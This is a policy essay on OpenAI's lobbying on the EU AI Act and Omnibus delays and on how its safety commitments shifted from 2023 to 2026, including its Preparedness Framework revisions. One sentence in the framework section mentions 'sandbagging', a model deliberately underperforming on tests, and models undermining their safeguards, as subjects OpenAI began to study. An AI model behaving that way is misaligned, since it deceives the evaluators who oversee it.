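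By then the Commission had proposed a delay itself. Its Digital Omnibus, published on 19 November 2025, would amend EU digital laws, including the AI Act. In OpenAI's second Blueprint, published in January 2026, Lehane welcomed the Commission's steps "to ease compliance timelines". OpenAI called simplification efforts like the Omnibus "essential" and proposed a one-year mission to align the definitions and thresholds in existing digital laws. It also wanted any new law to meet a high bar.

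The European Parliament approved the AI part of the Omnibus in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The AI part entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Act's duties for many high-risk systems would have started to apply (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan.

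The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk AI, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026). Rules for stand-alone systems will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Rules for AI inside products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The EU also added a ban, which took effect this month, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It withdrew nothing that already applied, so the duties on general-purpose models still stand.

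The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus disappointed her. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. That is a little harsh, because the EU also removed overlapping safety rules for machinery and eased some requirements for smaller businesses. But she is right that postponing a duty doesn't simplify it, and the postponement is the largest change.

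OpenAI got some of what it wanted, but the changes mostly benefit its customers. A bank that uses OpenAI's models to assess loans has longer to prepare, while OpenAI's own main duties did not change. It is hard to tell how much its lobbying contributed. Draghi had called for reform before the first Blueprint, and heise online reported in April 2025 that the EU was probably already discussing changes to the AI Act and its data protection law.

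### Do the rules hold Europe back?

The Decoder notes that both Meta and OpenAI have at times withheld AI products from the EU. This is the most direct evidence for OpenAI's complaint. Capital and energy are poor explanations for a product being available in America but not in Europe, because the same data centres could serve both. Rules, or uncertainty about them, are the likelier cause. But most of the AI Act did not yet apply when Altman complained in Berlin, so other laws, such as data protection, or worry about coming rules must have led companies to withhold products up to then.

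Europe's weak AI industry is a separate problem from slow launches. In the journal *Intereconomics*, Finger partly blames the AI Act for this weakness but also describes a long failure to turn research into business. EU researchers published 101,455 AI papers in 2022, against 81,130 from the United States. But by his calculation, the ten most valuable American AI companies are worth about 19 times as much as Europe's top ten. American companies had built much of that lead before the AI Act existed, so the Act cannot be the main reason for it, though it might make catching up harder.

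The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, puts more weight on money and building permits. It wants a unified European capital market, so that AI companies can raise as much as American ones do, and "special compute zones" with faster permitting. Permits are also rules, so someone can consistently believe that planning law holds back European data centres and that the AI Act does not. This is one reason why the claim that "Europe regulates too much" is unhelpful. National differences in company law and tax are also regulatory problems, but the usual remedy for them is a new EU law, like the single start-up structure in the Blueprint.

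OpenAI's own figures only partly support the idea that Europe is falling behind. For the second Blueprint, it measured how much reasoning its models did for the typical subscriber to ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan. The figure for EU countries was on average 17% above that for the world, although nine of them fell below the global average. This evidence is narrow because it covers only paying users and compares Europe with the whole world rather than with the United States. The Blueprint also cites Eurostat figures showing that 55% of large EU firms used AI in 2025, but only 17% of small ones. All of these firms are subject to EU law, so the gap must depend a good deal on money and expertise, though compliance may well cost small firms relatively more.

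OpenAI announced two European Stargate projects in 2025, both outside the EU. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes a 230-megawatt campus at Narvik that the British company Nscale would build with the Norwegian group Aker. It was to have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, with OpenAI as an early customer. In north-east England, Nscale and Nvidia were to help install 8,000 chips, and eventually up to 31,000.

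OpenAI paused the British project on 9 April 2026, saying it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identifies the regulation as Britain's rules on AI and copyright. Britain is outside the EU's AI Act, but that had not been enough to get the data centre built. Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI was cutting its spending plans before an expected stock market listing, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* suspected that wider uncertainties lay behind the decision.

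The Norwegian case supports that suspicion. OpenAI had praised Narvik for its abundant hydropower and cheap electricity, and in January 2026 it still listed Stargate Norway among its European projects. In April Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 additional chips there, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had held talks about the site but never concluded an agreement. Microsoft wanted the capacity under the same laws and with the same electricity supply, so OpenAI's own finances, or the terms on offer, explain its absence better than European regulation does.

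Electricity remains an obstacle in Britain for other companies as well as OpenAI. In October Microsoft confirmed that it had left a separate British data-centre deal with Nscale, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). Patrizio (2026), in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, attributes the decision to the wait for power.

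## Safety: OpenAI's position before, at and after Paris

Altman asked the US Congress to regulate his industry less than two years before he told Europeans that they didn't "have to regulate more". OpenAI continued much of its safety work in between, but it changed what it asked governments to require of AI companies.

### What OpenAI wanted before Paris

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) for a May hearing, Altman called regulation of AI "essential". He wanted developers of the most powerful models to test them before release, allow outside testing and publish the results. To ensure this, he suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold. He was blunter at the hearing. When a senator asked what he would do, he said he would "form a new agency" that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable systems,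 according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023).

Altman had expressed some of the Paris message before the summit, writing that OpenAI would work to maintain American leadership, that developers should build AI with democratic values in mind, and that the benefits of its tools "vastly outweigh the risks". His Paris message no longer included the earlier licensing proposal.

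Six days after the hearing, *Open AI's Statement on the Governance of Superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) addressed AI systems much smarter than people. It proposed that governments either set up a joint project for existing AI efforts to join or create an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear power (Fortune, 2023). The authority could inspect AI systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the world would "eventually" need something like it, so OpenAI's strictest proposal was for systems that did not yet exist.

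OpenAI (2023) published a statement on catastrophic risk for the Bletchley summit that autumn. The statement promised a Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI released the first version in December. It also planned to use 20% of the compute it had secured by June 2023 for Superalignment, a team with four years to work out how to control superintelligent AI. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. The company's safety update for Paris does not mention the 20%.

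OpenAI made firmer pledges at the Seoul summit, also in May 2024. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), it and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the French summit and to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They could revise their approach if they publicly explained why. OpenAI (2024) noted that the commitments matched steps it had already taken, so signing required little change at the time. In the same post, it said it would need to allow more time for safety testing before major launches.

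### The AI Act and the threat to leave

OpenAI was less keen on regulation in Brussels. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) obtained a white paper that the company sent to EU officials in September 2022, while they were still drafting the AI Act. OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, should not count as "high risk" by default, a label that would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. It also opposed an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose text or images could pass for human work.

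The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 included neither provision. It set a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", a separate category that OpenAI supported. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summed up the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate". His summary is fair, because OpenAI had offered its own safeguards as a reason for lighter treatment.

Altman's remarks in spring 2023 make it unlikely that OpenAI had fully changed its mind between the white paper and the Senate hearing eight months later, even though ChatGPT was released in between. Two days after the superintelligence statement, he said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Perrigo (2023) reports in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* that the high-risk label was still his main objection.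 Altman withdrew the threat within days, saying OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW (2023).

Wanting licences for the most powerful models is consistent with thinking it a mistake to treat every general-purpose model as high-risk. But the combination was also convenient for OpenAI, because Altman's written testimony did not say where the licensing threshold should lie, while the AI Act would apply to products that OpenAI was already selling.

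### The post of 7 February 2025

OpenAI's post on the Paris summit opens with economic growth, but its longest section is an update on safety pledges. Since the Seoul summit, OpenAI had published system cards, which are reports on a model's risks and testing, for five models. It had a network of outside "red teamers", who look for ways to make models do harm. The American and British AI safety institutes had tested two versions of its o1 model. OpenAI's longer document, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), adds that a board committee could delay a major release over safety concerns.

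This record is substantial, but the steps in it were voluntary. OpenAI did not ask governments for a licensing system or any other binding safety rule in either document.

In the post, OpenAI also mistakenly called itself a signatory to the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, with New Zealand joining later, but no companies. The governments wrote that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. OpenAI may have been thinking of the voluntary commitments it made with other AI companies in July 2023, which it described before the Bletchley summit. OpenAI did sign at Seoul.

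In Paris, Altman told Axios that the summit had a "very different energy" from Bletchley and Seoul. He said people were excited and were thinking "maybe we can figure out how to make this technology safe". His remark was friendlier to safety than Vance's line about hand-wringing. That enthusiasm may well bring more people and money to safety work, but it doesn't show that making AI safe has become easier.

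### A system card and a new framework

Two of the promises OpenAI made in the February post are easy to check. One concerned Deep Research, the agent Altman talked about at Station F. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced the agent's release on 2 February to subscribers on the $200-a-month Pro plan. Five days later, OpenAI promised to publish a system card before widening access. It published the card on 25 February, and Willison (2025) noted that subscribers paying $20 a month began to get the tool the same day.

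OpenAI barely kept the promise, and Pro subscribers had by then used the agent for 23 days without a system card. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) describes safety work from before the release, which suggests that only the public report was late. The agent scored "medium" in all four risk categories, the highest score at which OpenAI's rules allowed a release. A delay matters more for a model this close to the limit, because a small error in the tests could have hidden that it was over.

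OpenAI's other promise was to revise its Preparedness Framework later in 2025. It published the revised version on 15 April, with a log of the changes and its reasons for them, as the Seoul commitments required.

| | First version (2023) | Second version (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tracked | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
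| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Condition for release | Risk scores medium or below after safeguards | For models with High capability, safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | Risk scores high or below after safeguards | For models with Critical capability, safeguards apply during development too |

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with safeguards. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old score measured the risk left after safeguards, while the new label describes what a model can do without them. OpenAI could already release a very capable model under the old rule if safeguards brought its score down to medium. Release now requires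 a judgement that the safeguards are sufficient instead of a particular score, so outsiders have a less definite standard to hold OpenAI to.

Persuasion had been on OpenAI's list of risks since the Bletchley statement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved it out of the framework and into other policies, such as investigating misuse and restricting the use of its models for political campaigning. The company reasoned that the framework should cover only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that detects AI fakes, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake as models became more persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher from outside OpenAI found it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to measure before release. That difficulty is a good reason to monitor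 models after release, but it doesn't show that the harm would be small.

The most worrying addition to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival.

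The reasoning is that if people can already get help with a biological weapon from one model, little is gained by withholding it in another. That may be true in a single case, but if every developer reasons this way, their releases could together add a lot to the risk even if each adds only a little. Being "more protective than the rival" also requires little when the rival has no safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met. The Seoul commitments contain no exception for what competitors do, although they let companies revise their thresholds.

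Other changes made the framework stricter or more relevant. AI self-improvement got its own category, and OpenAI began to study "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on tests, and the ability of models to undermine their safeguards. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the update overall but objected that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which have been given extra training. In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The February promise covered only "frontier AI systems", so OpenAI could keep it by deciding which models counted as frontier.

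In Seoul, OpenAI had expected to need more testing time before major launches. Its 2025 framework instead relies heavily on automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases, with slower expert studies in some cases. That is sensible for small updates, but automated tests can only check for dangers that someone has already thought of.

### From a licence to a voluntary partnership

OpenAI's requests to the US government changed more than its internal rules did. In OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025) proposed that AI companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would share classified intelligence about threats with the companies and help them test models. In return for taking part, companies would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as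 those in the California bill SB 1047. Lehane counted 781 AI-related state bills that year and warned that a patchwork of laws could slow innovation.

Lehane's preference for one federal system over many state laws is consistent with Altman's 2023 proposal for a federal agency, and the two plans cover some of the same dangers. But Altman's agency could have revoked the licence of a company that ignored it, while a company that ignored Lehane's partnership would lose only the benefits of taking part. Lehane also wanted to override the state rules most directly concerned with catastrophic risk before any binding federal rule existed to replace them.

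He gave China as a reason. He argued that state laws, some of them modelled on the EU's, would be easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and could weaken American competitiveness and national security. The claim about enforcement is plausible, but a state can require safety tests of any company that sells there, and an American model can help a terrorist as much as a Chinese one.

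That month Lehane also told Axios that "maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity", nearly repeating what Pichai had said in Paris. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* contrasts this with Altman's 2023 request to Congress for a licensing agency and independent audits. Lehane said companies like OpenAI had become "pretty comfortable" with how they were deploying the technology. Experience with chatbots could justify some of that comfort, but it is weaker evidence about the next generation of models. In the framework it published a month later, OpenAI expected those models to create a meaningful risk of severe harm soon.

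When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that to keep its lead, America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). External testing takes time, so taken literally, this would rule out much of what he had recommended in 2023. He probably meant that regulation shouldn't slow companies down much, but that leaves open how much delay a dangerous model would justify.

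### The return of international oversight

In February 2026, at the AI summit in Delhi, Altman revived the idea of an IAEA for AI. He thought early versions of true superintelligence could be only a couple of years away. Mensch, the head of Mistral, told *Le Monde* and the radio station France Inter that such warnings were mostly a distraction, and that the real near-term danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote. Mensch competes with OpenAI, and the dangers Altman describes could be real even if warning about them benefits his company. But Mensch's criticism is awkward for OpenAI, which had removed persuasion from its framework the year before.

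Altman went further at the G7 summit in France in June. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told the leaders, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants*. He wanted governments to set global standards for deploying AI and said that "the citizens of the free world make the rules". That phrase leaves out China, but an international authority would need China to do for AI what the IAEA does for nuclear power.

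In November 2026 OpenAI signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with six countries and nine other companies. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States did not sign.

### Three explanations

The least likely explanation is that OpenAI's leaders stopped believing in severe risks. OpenAI kept testing its models for catastrophic risks, and within a year of his 2025 Senate testimony Altman was again asking for international oversight. Leaders who no longer believed in those risks would probably have wound down the safety work and stopped giving warnings.

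A narrower reversal is harder to rule out. Altman may still have thought the danger was real but decided, perhaps after DeepSeek's release, that an American licensing requirement would mainly hold back American companies. That view would have led him to oppose strict national rules and support international ones, which is roughly what he did. But it does not explain why OpenAI was already resisting the high-risk label in 2022.

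If OpenAI's shift was only a **change of emphasis**, its speeches would change while its safety work and policy requests stayed much the same. The February post fits this explanation well, and the framework fits it fairly well, despite the clause on rivals. OpenAI's signing of the EU code of practice also supports it. But a change of emphasis cannot explain why OpenAI changed its request from a licence to a voluntary partnership.

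If OpenAI was **adapting to its audience**, it would tell different governments different things at about the same time, and its requests would change as political power shifted. In March 2025 Lehane told Washington that state laws modelled on the EU's could undermine national security. In April, OpenAI told Europeans in its EU Economic Blueprint that it supported the central goal of the AI Act. The timing also fits. Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and before the Paris summit he called the new administration a "breath of fresh air", Nolan reports. The senators had also changed their questions since the 2023 hearing, which was mainly about safety.

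However, OpenAI signed a safety declaration that the United States did not, which it would have had little reason to do if it had only been trying to please the Trump administration. Altman's words to the G7 are less clear evidence, because by then Washington was intervening more. It had temporarily barred foreigners, on national security grounds, from using Anthropic's most powerful models.

The explanation that OpenAI adapted its message to its audience is also too easy to confirm, because almost any statement suits some part of an audience. It explains the change in OpenAI's requests to Washington better than the other two explanations do. Continued safety work alongside a new emphasis better describes what the company did internally. Supporting a binding rule on its current products, when addressing a government that did not want one, would be much stronger evidence of OpenAI's conviction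 than another call for an AI equivalent of the IAEA.
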